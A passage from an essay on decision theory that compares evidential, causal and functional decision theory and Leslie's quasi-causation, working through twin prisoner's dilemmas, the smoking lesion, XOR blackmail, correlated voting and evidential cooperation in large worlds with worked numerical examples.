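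Elementary probability supports Ahmed in the case of perfect twins. If Rose is certain that her twin will match her, nothing she learns about her own mind can weaken the correlation while she regards both acts as possible. The correlation would disappear only if she stopped believing that they are perfect twins.

### Deliberating until the news runs out

With imperfect twins, it matters how an agent comes to know what she will choose. Brian Skyrms modelled this as a gradual process. At each moment she has some probability of choosing each act, and she shifts towards whichever act EDT currently ranks higher. As she becomes surer of her choice, the correlation gap shrinks, because the act itself provides less new evidence.

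Skyrms found that such an agent can get stuck in Newcomb's problem, where EDT favours one box only while the gap is above 0.001. While she is undecided, the gap is large and she leans towards one box. As she grows more certain, the gap narrows, and once it falls below 0.001 she leans back towards two. She ends up almost certain that she will take one box. Two-boxers therefore cannot rely on deliberation to persuade a follower of EDT to take both boxes.

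Huttegger changes one assumption, so that thinking narrows the gap even if the agent gets no closer to a decision, and keeps narrowing it when the two acts look equally good. She may lean towards one box at first, but the gap eventually falls below 0.001 and she ends up taking both. Rose's game would go the same way with a threshold of 0.5. If she started with a gap of 0.84, she would lean towards cooperating at first but end up defecting.

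Huttegger accepts that the gap stays open if the agent thinks the predictor knows something about her decision-making that she cannot discover by reflection. He says that such an agent does not act "with integrity", meaning that she does not regard her choice as resting purely on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. That seems a fair description of someone whose choices have hidden causes, but it fits Rose less naturally, because she may lack only the result of reasoning that she and her twin have not yet finished.

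Lewis's more general objection to the tickle defence was that decision theory should also advise people who know themselves less well, though he granted that a fully rational agent who knows herself will never face a Newcomb problem. Huttegger replies that CDT is also demanding, since its followers have to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, and that he is comparing the best version of each theory.

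Even the best versions agree only to a limited extent. Khan applies Huttegger's model to the story in which Death predicts whether you will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10, and fleeing subtracts 1. Let *m* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if you stay, and *n* the probability that he is in Aleppo if you flee. Staying is worth 10*m* and fleeing is worth 9 − 10*n*, so you should stay if *m* + *n* is above 0.9 and flee if it is below.

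In Newcomb's problem and in Rose's game, the choice depends on the difference between two such probabilities, which reflection drives to zero, but here it depends on their sum. If reflection moves the two probabilities towards each other at the same rate, their sum stays the same, and you choose whichever act your starting beliefs favoured. One sophisticated form of CDT recommends fleeing with a probability of 0.474, and Khan shows that deliberation under EDT would reach that figure only by a contrived route. So the tickle defence does not turn EDT into CDT in general, and it makes Rose defect only if it can remove a correlation that comes from shared reasoning.

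### A lesion that affects how people reason

The defence assumes that the gene works through desires. Neal describes a lesion that works through decision rules instead. Everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that the lesion causes cancer and that smoking doesn't. People with the lesion tend to reason as CDT recommends, and so they smoke, while people without it tend to reason in some way that leads them to abstain. Since everyone has the same craving, you have no evidence of whether you have the lesion before you decide, and your decision is itself evidence of whether you have it.

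EDT now favours abstaining, even for an agent who knows her own desires. But Leslie's restricted rule still favours smoking, because a lesion is a factor behind behaviour.

Ahmed and Eells both rejected cases of this kind. Ahmed argued that a lesion that really promoted smoking would do so even among people who had never heard of the correlation, and for them the choice of decision theory makes no difference. Neal answers that everyone in his story has heard of the correlation. He also finds it odd that Ahmed dismisses this route here but relies on something like it for the prisoners. Eells held that no common cause affects which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show that careful people can persist in mistakes about decision theory, whichever side is mistaken.

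A commenter on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* describes a contrasting case. A superhuman predictor examines Susan as an embryo, works out whether she will smoke, and gives her a cancer-causing lesion if she will. The probabilities can be the same as in Neal's story, and EDT again favours abstaining. But if the predictor worked by modelling Susan, Leslie's rule now favours abstaining too, because by smoking she would quasi-cause the model to smoke, and the model's smoking caused the predictor to plant the lesion. EDT has to treat the two problems alike because their probabilities are the same, while Leslie's rule can treat them differently because it also considers how those probabilities arose.

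### What the restriction costs

Leslie's rule also shares a problem with CDT. In an example from Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose living in such a world is worth 10 to him, his own death is worth −100, and he gives himself a 1 per cent chance of being a psychopath, which would rise to 95 per cent if he pressed.

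- By CDT, pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so he should press.
- By EDT, it is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, so he should not.

Paul cannot quasi-cause his psychopathy, because it is a factor behind his behaviour. Leslie's rule therefore seems to require him to use the 1 per cent figure and to recommend pressing, which looks reckless.

*Egan and Agents* tries to repair EDT instead. For any feature of the world that matters to the agent, correlates with her act and does not depend causally on it, she checks whether EDT would mislead her if that feature were already settled. If so, she replaces its two conditional probabilities with a single "fictive" one. This removes EDT's odd verdict against eating chocolate for someone whose migraines and love of chocolate have a common cause, and the paper argues that Paul still should not press. But a twin's choice also matters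 to Rose, correlates with her act and does not depend causally on it. The same test would seem to remove that correlation from her reasoning too, leaving her with a reason to defect and losing the cooperation that Leslie wanted to defend.

Another commenter on the smoking post suggests a remedy Leslie could use. Epidemiologists often ask what a treatment does to the people who would naturally take it, rather than to people on average. In the ordinary lesion problem, stopping natural smokers from smoking would not reduce their cancer, so they may as well smoke. In a variant based on Egan's idea, a rare gene makes people smoke and also makes smoking dangerous *for them*, so stopping natural smokers would save lives. Paul could likewise treat his inclination to press as evidence about his nature, and so about what the button would do to him, and then count only what his act would cause or quasi-cause.

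### Cases where evidence and ensuring come apart

If Rose is certain that she will cooperate, EDT's formula gives no value for defecting. Spohn met the same problem when he defined his equilibria, and both he and Huttegger solve it by considering agents who are almost certain of what they will do. EDT's advice then agrees with Leslie's. Leslie doesn't need this fix, because his conditional, that Rose's twin would defect if she did, may be true even when she is certain that she will cooperate.

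Suppose Rose's twin cooperated an hour ago and Rose has seen this. Under EDT, defecting is now worth 3 to Rose and cooperating 2, because her own act gives her no further evidence about her twin's. Leslie holds that a chooser quasi-causes choices that a replica has already made, and that ensuring does not depend on what anybody knows, so seeing the twin's choice should not break the link. He could reply that Rose is in a different situation from her twin, because Rose has seen the other's choice and her twin had nothing to look at.

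That reply fails if each twin sees an accurate forecast of the other's choice, because their situations are then identical. Followers of EDT would defect whatever they saw, so only forecasts of defection could be accurate, and each twin would get 1. Twins who treated the link as still holding could both see forecasts of cooperation, both cooperate, and each get 2. Leslie does not discuss such a case. If he thinks Rose may defect once she knows what her twin will do, ensuring starts to look like evidence after all.

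**Correlation due to selection.** Suppose an organiser forecasts Rose's choice from her schooling and Bill's from his birthplace, then pairs them because the forecasts agree. Neither player knows which facts the organiser used. Each forecast is right 90 per cent of the time, and forecasts of cooperation and defection are equally common. The players' choices then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so Rose should cooperate.

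But nothing in the players' natures explains the match. They are like the two aspirin-takers, except that someone sought them out and paired them. Leslie's rule gives Rose no reason to cooperate, and neither does FDT, since the organiser runs neither player's decision procedure. This case is a purer test than the smoking lesion because there is no shared gene to argue about.

**XOR blackmail.** Yudkowsky and Soares use a stranger example of selection against EDT. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer who knows the truth, and who can predict you perfectly, writes to ask for $1,000. The letter explains that she sends it only if exactly one of these is true: the house is sound and you will pay, or it has termites and you will not. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".)

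Once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that the house is sound, and refusing is proof of termites. Under EDT, paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so you should pay. The tickle defence cannot break the link between your reply and the termites while you regard both replies as possible, for the same reason that it cannot break the link between the choices of perfect twins.

But paying doesn't make termites any less likely. Suppose the chance of termites is 1 per cent. People who always refuse lose $10,000 on average. People who always pay have termites just as often, but they also get the letter and pay $1,000 whenever their house is sound, so they lose $10,990 on average. You should refuse under both CDT and FDT. Under FDT, this is because the blackmailer's letter depends on your decision procedure and the termites do not.

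Leslie's restriction also seems to favour refusing. By paying, you would quasi-cause the blackmailer's model of you to pay, which affects whether she writes but not whether the house has termites. But suppose the house has termites and you refuse. Had you paid, the letter would never have come, and you would have had nothing to pay for. Followers of FDT deal with this by asking how their decision procedure should respond to such letters. Leslie offers no comparable step, so he would have to say whether agents should hold fixed what they have already observed.

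### Where should disagreement with CDT begin?

In August 2026 Neal presented a series of problems that starts with the smoking lesion and gets gradually closer to Newcomb's problem. The series goes from a lesion that affects desires to one that affects decision rules, and then to an *impersonal* Newcomb problem. He argues that if you agree with CDT about the first problem, you will find no good point in the series to stop agreeing with it.

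Here the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It samples a population, say the adults of Toronto, and fills every opaque box if most people would take one box and none if most would take two. Participants learn only that the share of one-boxers is either 80 or 20 per cent. If you think these equally likely and regard yourself as typical, then choosing one box should raise your probability that one-boxers are the majority to

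0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore favours one box. But either everyone's opaque box contains $1 million or no one's does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers around them. Neal concludes that the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" no longer works against two-boxers.

A one-boxer could widen the comparison to many cities, half with 80 per cent one-boxers and half with 20 per cent. One-boxers would then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. But Neal can answer that one-boxers average more because most of them live in cities where most people one-box, and an individual's choice doesn't change which kind of city they live in.

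Neal thinks a real predictor in the standard Newcomb problem could reach useful accuracy by sorting people into categories. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading, and perhaps for those reasons in how they choose. The predictor might rely on church lists, library records or bowling scores. You don't know which of many shared influences links your choice to the forecast, but whichever it is, you would do better to take both boxes. Neal suspects that people take one box because they can't picture these many possible causes as clearly as a single lesion.

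In his view, a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating your thoughts. You might then be the simulation, so even causal decision theory recommends taking only one box.

Comparing the rules across this series shows where each departs from CDT. Leslie does not discuss Neal's problems, so his column applies the restriction that a person can quasi-cause other people's behaviour but not the factors behind it.

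| Problem | CDT | Leslie's restricted rule | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion affects desires | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke, if the agent knows her desires |
| Lesion affects decision rules | Smoke | Smoke | Abstain |
| Impersonal Newcomb problem | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, forecast by category | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, forecast by simulation | One box | One box | One box |

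Leslie's rule switches to one-boxing in the impersonal problem because the forecast there rests on what other people did. If you and the sampled Torontonians are alike, then taking one box tends to quasi-cause them to have done the same, and their choices determined what went into the boxes. Leslie can therefore give Neal a reason for drawing the line there. The position is somewhat uncomfortable, though, since it commits him to one-boxing in a city where every two-boxer is richer.

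Neal also argues, against both EDT and Leslie, that someone has no reason to abstain from smoking before she finds out whether she has the lesion, because she would smoke whichever answer she learned. The philosopher John Pollock used an imaginary gene test to make the same point about Newcomb's problem. Ahmed replies that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because her act is a symptom of what is in the box only before it. Anyone who insists that this change is irrelevant is assuming that EDT is false.

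That reply is consistent, but it has an awkward consequence. Neal supposes that a follower of EDT would pay to learn whether she has the lesion, so that she could then smoke without taking it as evidence of the lesion. With some numbers, she would instead pay not to find out, as Wells's Eva paid not to see the light. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, but only a tenth of those who abstain without being tested have it. If smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, abstaining untested is worth −1 to her, while taking the test and then smoking is worth 1 − 5 = −4.

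Neal likens the prisoner's dilemma to the impersonal problem because nobody has made a forecast about either prisoner in particular. If Sue's choice helps predict Alice's, it helps just as much to predict the choice of any other embezzler of the same type. He therefore recommends defecting. The comparison fits strangers from one population better than it fits Rose and her perfect twin, who resembles Rose in particular.

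### Three ways to develop the account

Leslie could accept that quasi-causation reduces to EDT and treat the idea as a vivid way of teaching EDT. He would gain EDT's precise formula and Ahmed's defence of it. Ahmed argues that taking causes into account never improves on EDT's advice and sometimes leads to worse advice.

One of his examples comes from quantum physics. Two separated devices each have three settings and display "yes" or "no" when a particle arrives. The displays always agree on the same setting, but only a quarter of the time on different settings. You choose two different settings and bet either that the displays will agree, which pays 2, or that they will differ, which pays 1. By EDT the first bet is worth 0.5 and the second 0.75, so you should bet that they differ.

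Suppose a causal theorist thinks neither setting affects the other device, and so treats the particles as already carrying an answer for each setting. With three settings and two possible answers, at least two settings must have the same answer. So for some pair of settings, the chance of agreement must be at least a third, and betting on agreement looks at least as good as betting on a difference. Anyone who keeps making that bet does worse in the long run. The causal theorist can deny that the particles carry answers, but she must then explain what stays fixed when she imagines choosing other settings.

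This first option would require Leslie to drop the restriction. He would then have to cooperate with a partner whom an organiser had merely matched to him, pay the blackmailer, and abstain when a lesion affects decision rules. He would also have to give up his claim that ensuring is more than evidence, since only the evidence would affect what anyone should do.

He could instead keep CDT's formula and count a replica's act among the effects of one's own. That preserves the restriction and the idea that agents should care about what they bring about. But quasi-causation, unlike ordinary causation, runs in both directions. Price's subjectivism and Spohn's entangled decisions show how much of the ordinary concept one may have to change. A causalist can also reject this wider use of "cause", which leaves the old dispute over whether a "cause" of this kind gives anyone a reason to act.

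The remaining option is a separate theory of when, and how much, one agent's behaviour depends on another's. This option fits Leslie's examples best, since it could include the double's throw and exclude the gene, the termites and the matched stranger. FDT is the most developed attempt, but it has no general method for deciding where the arrows in its graphs go, and it handles exact copies far better than near-copies. Leslie measures an imperfect link only by how often the replica matches, which is the same measure the collapse argument uses. To escape that argument, he would have to measure how much two agents' reasoning has in common without inferring it from how often they agree.

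## How similar two agents must be

The payoffs alone determine how strongly Rose must be linked to Bill for cooperation to be her better choice, and one line of algebra gives the threshold. It is much harder to say what the two must have in common to be linked that strongly. Leslie uses "replica" both for something that resembles an agent and for something that does what the agent does, so the word covers both the similarity and the link.

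### When cooperating is worth the cost

Suppose that cooperating costs Rose *c* and gives Bill *b*, and that his cooperating costs and gives the same. Let *x* and *y* again be the probabilities that he cooperates given that she does and given that she defects. Measured from what she would have if neither gave anything, cooperating is worth *bx* − *c* to her under EDT, and defecting is worth *by*. So she should cooperate when

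*x* − *y* > *c*/*b*

The left side is the correlation gap. The right side is Lewis's ratio *r*.

| | Cost of cooperating | Gain if the other cooperates | Gap needed | Chance of matching needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rose's game** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| **Newcomb's sums** | 1,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars | 0.001 | 50.05% |
| **One-minute case** | 1 minute | 1,000,000 minutes | 0.000001 | 50.00005% |

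In Leslie's one-minute case, confessing adds one minute of freedom to the million minutes a prisoner gets if the other stays silent. He thinks it would be "science fiction" to deny that two prisoners could be correlated as weakly as this case requires. He is probably right that the gap between two people is hardly ever exactly zero, but a gap that small could as easily be negative, and nobody could measure it. If researchers watched pairs of players, half of whom cooperated, the error in the measured gap would be roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of pairs. A hundred pairs would be plenty to detect a gap of 0.5, but a gap of 0.001 would take several million pairs, and the one-minute gap several trillion.

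People's intuitions do not follow the formula closely. Leslie quotes Nozick's guess that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. At that accuracy the gap is 0.2, two hundred times what EDT requires. The expected value of taking one box is 600,000 dollars, compared with 401,000 for taking both. Leslie says he would take only one.

The threshold rises when an agent stands to lose a lot by cooperating. Leslie warns that when someone proposes a revolution against a tyrant, it would be very poor advice, and immoral, to encourage people to assume that many others will do as they do. The formula shows why, since a would-be rebel who stands to lose nearly as much as the revolution could bring needs others to make the same choice almost without fail.

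The last column of the table is based on the assumption that Bill is equally likely to match Rose whether she cooperates or defects. If that probability is *m*, the gap is 2*m* − 1. But suppose Bill is trusting by habit, and cooperates with probability 0.95 if Rose cooperates and 0.6 if she defects. The gap is then only 0.35, so she should defect. Yet if she cooperated in nine games out of ten, they would match in almost 90 per cent of their games.

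The formula also assumes that cooperating costs the same whatever the other player does. In Hofstadter's game by post, it cost 2 dollars against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. A follower of EDT should cooperate in that game when 3*x* is greater than 1 + 4*y*. A gap of 0.4 between *x* and *y* is therefore enough if *x* is 0.5 and *y* is 0.1, but not if *x* is 0.9 and *y* is 0.5.

### What the likeness has to consist in

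Two agents can be similar in their physical make-up, the algorithm they run, their style of reasoning or their past choices. Any of these similarities can support a correlation between their choices, but none guarantees one.

An atom-for-atom duplicate in a duplicate room gives the most secure link, at least if chance plays no part, but Rose does not need so exact a copy. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld considers near-copies with small differences, such as a lost childhood memory, more skill at basketball, or reading the rules of the game in Arial rather than Times New Roman. He expects the correlation to stay strong as long as the differences do not affect the agents' reasoning. That seems right when the agents have clear reasons for their choice. If they find the two acts almost equally attractive, however, a trivial difference could lead them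 to choose differently.

If reasoning is what counts, physical similarity may not matter at all. Leslie points out that two human brains in cross-section look different even to the naked eye, while people from the same military academy, prison or convent often say and do "quite ludicrously similar" things. Two computers built from different parts can run the same program, and under functional decision theory this similarity is the one that counts. But running the same algorithm is not enough to make two agents choose alike. If a program cooperates when its serial number is even and defects when it is odd, two copies with consecutive numbers will always choose differently.

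Humans don't share bodies or code, so the relevant similarity between them has to lie in how they reason. How closely a player is linked to others depends partly on why she acts. Oesterheld's rule is that acting for a reason gives you no evidence about what people unmoved by that reason will do. Suppose Rose plays against nineteen people who all make fun of superrationality. If she cooperates because of the argument from symmetry, she learns nothing about what they will do. But if she cooperates out of kindness, she gets some evidence about what the kind players will do, whatever they think of the argument.

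The same rule explains why a player cannot secure the others' cooperation with a policy that exempts only himself. A player named Dennis might hope to settle that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", because he wants everyone else to cooperate while he defects. The other players do not care about Dennis, but each has the same kind of reason to exempt themselves. If his reasoning is evidence of anything about them, it is evidence that they are making exceptions for themselves too.

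A record of matching choices is the easiest similarity for outsiders to check, but it may be the least informative. Suppose Rose and Bill have each cooperated in a hundred games out of a hundred. Because Rose never defected, the record does not show how Bill behaves when she does. Oesterheld notes that if two agents always make the same decision, their choices are uncorrelated in the resulting statistics. He therefore treats the correlation as a matter of what one should believe about a similar agent before seeing it act.

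Even agents who have matched across varied choices may not match in a new one. Two people who chose alike when a dollar was at stake may choose differently when a year's salary is, because the larger sum brings in fears and loyalties that the smaller one didn't. Leslie's man and frog both flinch from a pin, but this gives the man no reason to expect the frog to match him in anything else. Past agreement supports a prediction about the present choice only if whatever produced the agreement is at work again. Someone who knew that it was would be relying on shared reasons, with the record as evidence for them.

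### What the agents already know

The correlation gap also depends on what Rose knows, even if she and Bill stay the same. Suppose half of all people are trusting and half are wary. Trusting people cooperate 90 per cent of the time and wary people 10 per cent. Rose knows that Bill shares her temperament but not which temperament it is. If she cooperates, she should be 90 per cent sure that both are trusting, so the chance that Bill cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. If she defects, it is 18 per cent. The gap is 0.64, and she should cooperate.

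Now a friend who knows them both tells her that she is trusting. Bill must be trusting too, so there is a 90 per cent chance that he will cooperate whatever she does. The gap between his probability of cooperating if she cooperates and if she defects falls to zero, so she should defect. Learning about Bill's temperament instead of her own would have had the same effect. The tickle defence relies on this effect, which does not occur with perfect twins.

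Oesterheld describes a game in which every player hears a reliable forecast of the others' choices. Twenty people play by post. Cooperating gives every other player 2 dollars, and defecting gives oneself 5. As one player hands in a card marked "C", the postal worker tells him that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect, and that he and his colleagues have forecast these games for years and are almost never wrong. The forecast is now much better evidence of what the others will do than the player's own choice is, so EDT favours defecting. EDT would favour defecting even if the forecast were that everyone else would cooperate. But the postal worker has given forecasts to all the other players too, and most of them defect for the same reason. If all twenty defect, they get 5 dollars each, whereas they would have got 38 each if all had cooperated.

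The information helps each player who receives it but harms the group. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power", adapting a phrase of Paul Almond's. His remedy is for players to commit themselves before they reach the post office, or to adopt a decision theory that has them act as they would have committed to act before they received the information; players who have done neither cannot avoid the harm.

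Not all news has this effect. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden distinguishes evidence that predictably shrinks a correlation from evidence that may raise or lower it but leaves it the same on average. In the example of the two temperaments, suppose Rose thinks it equally likely that Bill shares hers and that someone picked him at random. The gap is then half of 0.64, or 0.32, and she should defect. If she can find out whether he shares her temperament, but not which temperament it is, the gap will become either 0.64 or zero. She would cooperate in the first case, for an expected gain of 0.28 over defecting, and defect in the second, losing nothing. Finnveden argues that followers of EDT will give up some of their payoff for a test like this if the amount is small enough. They have to be careful about learning what the other player will do before they choose,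 but they don't have to avoid information in general.

The gap also doesn't have to be the same in both directions. In Finnveden's example, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay 1 dollar to send 3 dollars to either of the others. Alice's choice is good evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's and Carol's about Alice's, with a gap of 0.5 each time and no link in the reverse direction. Alice should send money to Carol, because that makes it more likely that Bob sends money to Alice, and her expected gain is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 dollars. If she sent money to Bob, that would be evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which doesn't help Alice. Each player therefore sends money to the player whose choice is evidence about their own.

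These examples take the probabilities as given. Real agents have to estimate them, and two careful agents may disagree. Suppose Rose and Bill are programs that can read each other's code, but the code is too complex for either of them to run to the end. Rose becomes more confident that they will give the same output when she notices that the two programs have the same layout, and less confident when she notices that Bill's program defects whenever it meets an error. She has to judge how much weight each clue deserves, and experience does little to correct her judgement because she never sees what Bill would have done alongside the act she rejected.

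Mistakes of this kind can therefore last. Suppose Rose doesn't make Bill an offer because she believes it would put him off, when in fact he would have welcomed it. They fail to cooperate, and neither sees any evidence that her belief is wrong. Rose could get that evidence by occasionally choosing the act that looks worse to her, but she would give something up each time and might break up cooperation that was going well. This hardly matters for near-copies, because almost any sensible way of weighing the clues will make them confident that their choices will match. As agents become less similar, the estimate of how likely they are to match depends more on who makes it.

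### Voting with the like-minded

Weak correlations can matter if there are enough of them. In the game by post, cooperating costs 5 dollars and could bring in 2 dollars from each of nineteen people, so it is worthwhile if the gap with each of them is more than 5/38, or about 0.13. With only two other players, even perfect copies would do better to defect, because cooperating could bring in at most 4 dollars.

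Leslie applies this to the puzzle of why anyone votes, given that a single vote almost never decides an election. In his imaginary party of exact replicas, each member who votes ensures that all the others vote too. In a real election, a Democrat's fellow Democrats each have at most a slight tendency to act as he does, but Leslie argues that among several million people this can still make it almost certain that a hundred or more will do so.

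He gives no way of estimating the tendency, but one follows from treating a voter as a sample of one. Suppose she thinks of herself as a typical member of a party with five million supporters. She expects a share *μ* of them to vote, and her uncertainty about that share has a standard deviation of *σ*. The gap between her and any other supporter is then

*σ*² / (*μ*(1 − *μ*))

If she expects a turnout of 60 per cent, give or take one percentage point, this is 0.0001/0.24, or about 0.0004. She should therefore expect about 2,000 more of the five million to vote if she votes than if she does not. This difference is proportional to the square of her uncertainty, so it shrinks quickly as she learns more. If she knew the turnout to within a tenth of a point from good polling, the difference would be only about 20 votes.

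Leslie mentions the figure of twenty himself, and he allows that a swing of that size is often trivial. He also concedes that his getting out of bed brings out Republicans who are like him in many respects. Suppose the voter has five million opponents and a gap of 0.0003 with each. Her vote is then accompanied by 2,000 more votes from supporters and 1,500 more from opponents, so her party has a net gain of 501 votes, including her own.

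Leslie expects the balance to favour his side because other Democrats resemble him more than Republicans do, but it also depends on how many people are on each side. If the voter has seven million opponents instead of five million, her vote is correlated with 2,100 of theirs, and her party is 99 votes worse off if she votes, even though each supporter is still more like her than each opponent is. In a close race, EDT would then have her stay at home. The balance also depends heavily on why she votes. Fine weather brings out both parties, whereas enthusiasm for a candidate should mostly bring out one.

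*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) observes that nearly all philosophers who ask whether voting is worthwhile have considered only what a vote would change. The paper argues that correlations should count too. Its example is a voter in New Jersey, where forecasters give the better candidate between 56 and 64 per cent of the vote. Under CDT, she may as well abstain. But the factors that influence whether she votes also influence similar people in states where the result is in doubt, so under EDT the better candidate is more likely to win nationally given that she votes.

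*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* considers the objection that polls and past results make one person's choice worthless as evidence. It replies that swing states remain uncertain whatever the polls show, and that polls can also reveal how alike voters are. Both points are fair, but the first is a large concession, since under the sample-of-one formula a person's vote has value as evidence only if the polls leave some uncertainty. Another objection is that opponents may turn out in equal numbers. The paper answers that exact cancellation is hard to imagine. That is true, but it shows only that the balance is unlikely to be zero, and a voter needs it to be positive.

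If the balance is positive, the benefit could be substantial. The paper cites an estimate by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan that a voter in a swing state has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election. A vote associated with a net gain of 501 votes in such a state would raise the chance of victory by roughly one in twenty thousand.

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* also accepts the odd consequence that, under EDT, someone who votes more or less at random and finds that she has always picked the loser should vote for the candidate she wants to lose. Leslie need not agree. If nothing in the voter's nature explains her record, it is a coincidence, as with the two aspirin-takers, and her vote quasi-causes nothing.

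### Cooperation across a large universe

Even weak correlations are rare among people who can poll, observe and question one another, and Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few practical consequences on Earth. In 2017 he proposed that it could matter a great deal between civilisations too far apart ever to affect or observe each other. This idea is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. It requires a universe large enough to contain very many agents, as it would be if space were infinite, and agents who care about what happens in places they can never reach.

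Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 to her, or help build a happy and inventive society, which is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art may live in a world that has plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that would be easy to relieve. If the two think alike, each agent's decision to serve the other's values is evidence that the other is serving hers.

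In his simplest case, there are *n* agents whose choices match perfectly. Each can produce either a benefit *s* for their own values or a benefit *h* for the values of each of *k* agents picked at random from the *n*. If all of them help, each of the *n* helpers has a *k*/*n* chance of picking any given agent, so each agent can expect a benefit of *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *h* = *kh*. They should therefore help others whenever *kh* is greater than *s*. With *k* = 1, an agent should give her own values no priority and do whatever produces the larger benefit.

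Real agents would not match perfectly, and most would not match at all, but Oesterheld replies that tiny correlations add up. Even if 99.99 per cent of agents ignore arguments like this one, a billion may still take them into account. If one agent's cooperation makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more cooperators. Free riders do not necessarily dilute the benefits, because an act that serves a value benefits everyone who holds it. They would do so only if their values differed from the cooperators' and the cooperators could not tell which values belonged to which group.

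Some of the correlations could surely be negative, so that one agent's cooperation is a sign of another's defection, but Oesterheld shows that negative correlations cannot add up as positive ones can. If *A* always does the opposite of *B*, and *B* the opposite of *C*, then *A* and *C* always agree. More generally, the variance of the total number of cooperators cannot be negative, which limits how far agents can be opposed on average. If all are equally likely to cooperate, an average agent's gaps with all the others cannot sum to less than −1, however many others there are, while positive gaps can sum to almost the number of agents. An agent who has no reason to think herself unusual can therefore expect at worst a small loss from negative correlations.

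*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the proposal as a bargaining problem between agents of different *types*, where a type consists of an agent's values and circumstances. The model makes two main assumptions. The first is that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each part of the universe, which suits someone who wants to maximize total welfare but not someone who cares about the average. The second is that an agent's beliefs and strategy depend only on its type, not on where it lives.

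When there are very many agents, what any one of them does for her own values hardly affects the total. An agent deciding whether to compromise should therefore consider all the agents who would act as she does. If her type compromises, she loses what the others of her type would have done for her values and gains what agents of other types do for them. Treutlein shows that compromise benefits her only if the gains outweigh the losses, with each weighted by the probability she assigns to another agent being of the relevant type. If she is certain that all the others share her type, she has nobody to trade with.

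In one of Treutlein's examples, two types of agent have equal resources, and the benefit to each type's values grows with the square root of the resources spent on them. If each agent assigns probability *p* to another agent being of the other type, then in the best even-handed compromise each agent spends a share *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) of its resources on the other type's values.

- If *p* is 0.5, each agent spends half their resources on the other type, and both types do 41 per cent better than without the compromise.
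- If *p* is 0.25, each spends 10 per cent, and the gain is about 5 per cent.
- If *p* is 0.1, each spends about 1 per cent, and the gain is about 0.6 per cent.

The gains are roughly proportional to the square of *p*, because partners who expect less from each other also give less. They shrink more slowly as *p* falls if the benefits grow with the logarithm of the resources, since the first small contribution to a neglected value then does more good. Treutlein argues that the same probabilities can account for doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to cooperate. A weaker correlation with one type of agent than with another therefore has the same effect as a smaller *p*.

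That makes the model a good way to judge an objection in DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025). He argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not, and doubts that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) should guide what humans or early AI systems do. Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) gives a reason to expect this difference in correlation ("cause prio" is the choice of which good causes to work on). Buhler argues that when two agents' decisions are correlated, the most likely explanation is a shared origin, such as common genes or experiences, and that a shared origin also tends to produce shared values.

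Oesterheld had answered an earlier form of this worry by pointing out that agents with any values can follow the same decision theory. Buhler replies that the agents must also process evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence, and that a person's reasoning can vary with her mood or with who is talking to her. He asks whether Alice, after lunch, should expect a closer match with herself before lunch or with a stranger from another galaxy who accepts superrationality. Nearly everyone would pick the earlier Alice, who shares her values.

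The comparison shows that the correlation with any one stranger is weaker, but not that the correlations with all strangers together are weaker, so the reply that tiny correlations add up has some force. But large numbers also increase the total correlation with agents who share your values. Suppose a billion agents share your values, with a gap of 0.1 each, and a trillion have other values, with a gap of 0.0001 each. If you compromise, you should expect 100 million more agents in each group to do so, which corresponds to a *p* of one half. Now suppose the second group also numbers only a billion. You should then expect only 100,000 more of its members to compromise, while 100 million more agents who share your values divert resources from those values. In the square-root example, the best compromise would spend about a millionth of your resources on the other group, and the gain would be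 less than a ten-thousandth of one per cent. Ten million extra cooperators in the other group are therefore a reason to compromise only if they are not vastly outnumbered by the extra agents who share your values and compromise along with you, and nobody has an estimate of that ratio.

An agent who decided to cooperate would still have to know what the strangers want. Buhler thinks the agent would need unrealistically accurate simulations to find out, and that by guessing she would probably sacrifice her own aims for nothing. The explainer *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* suggests avoiding the guess by favouring acts that serve many different values at once, such as making future AI systems cooperative towards values other than their own. The agent then needs to know less, but she must still assume that the agents linked to her are among those who benefit.

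## Formal measures of similarity in games

So far Rose has had to judge how closely Bill's choice is linked to hers. Game theorists and computer scientists have tried to include the link in the description of the game, so that they can calculate its consequences. Their four main approaches compare different things, and only two of them need evidential reasoning to reach cooperation.

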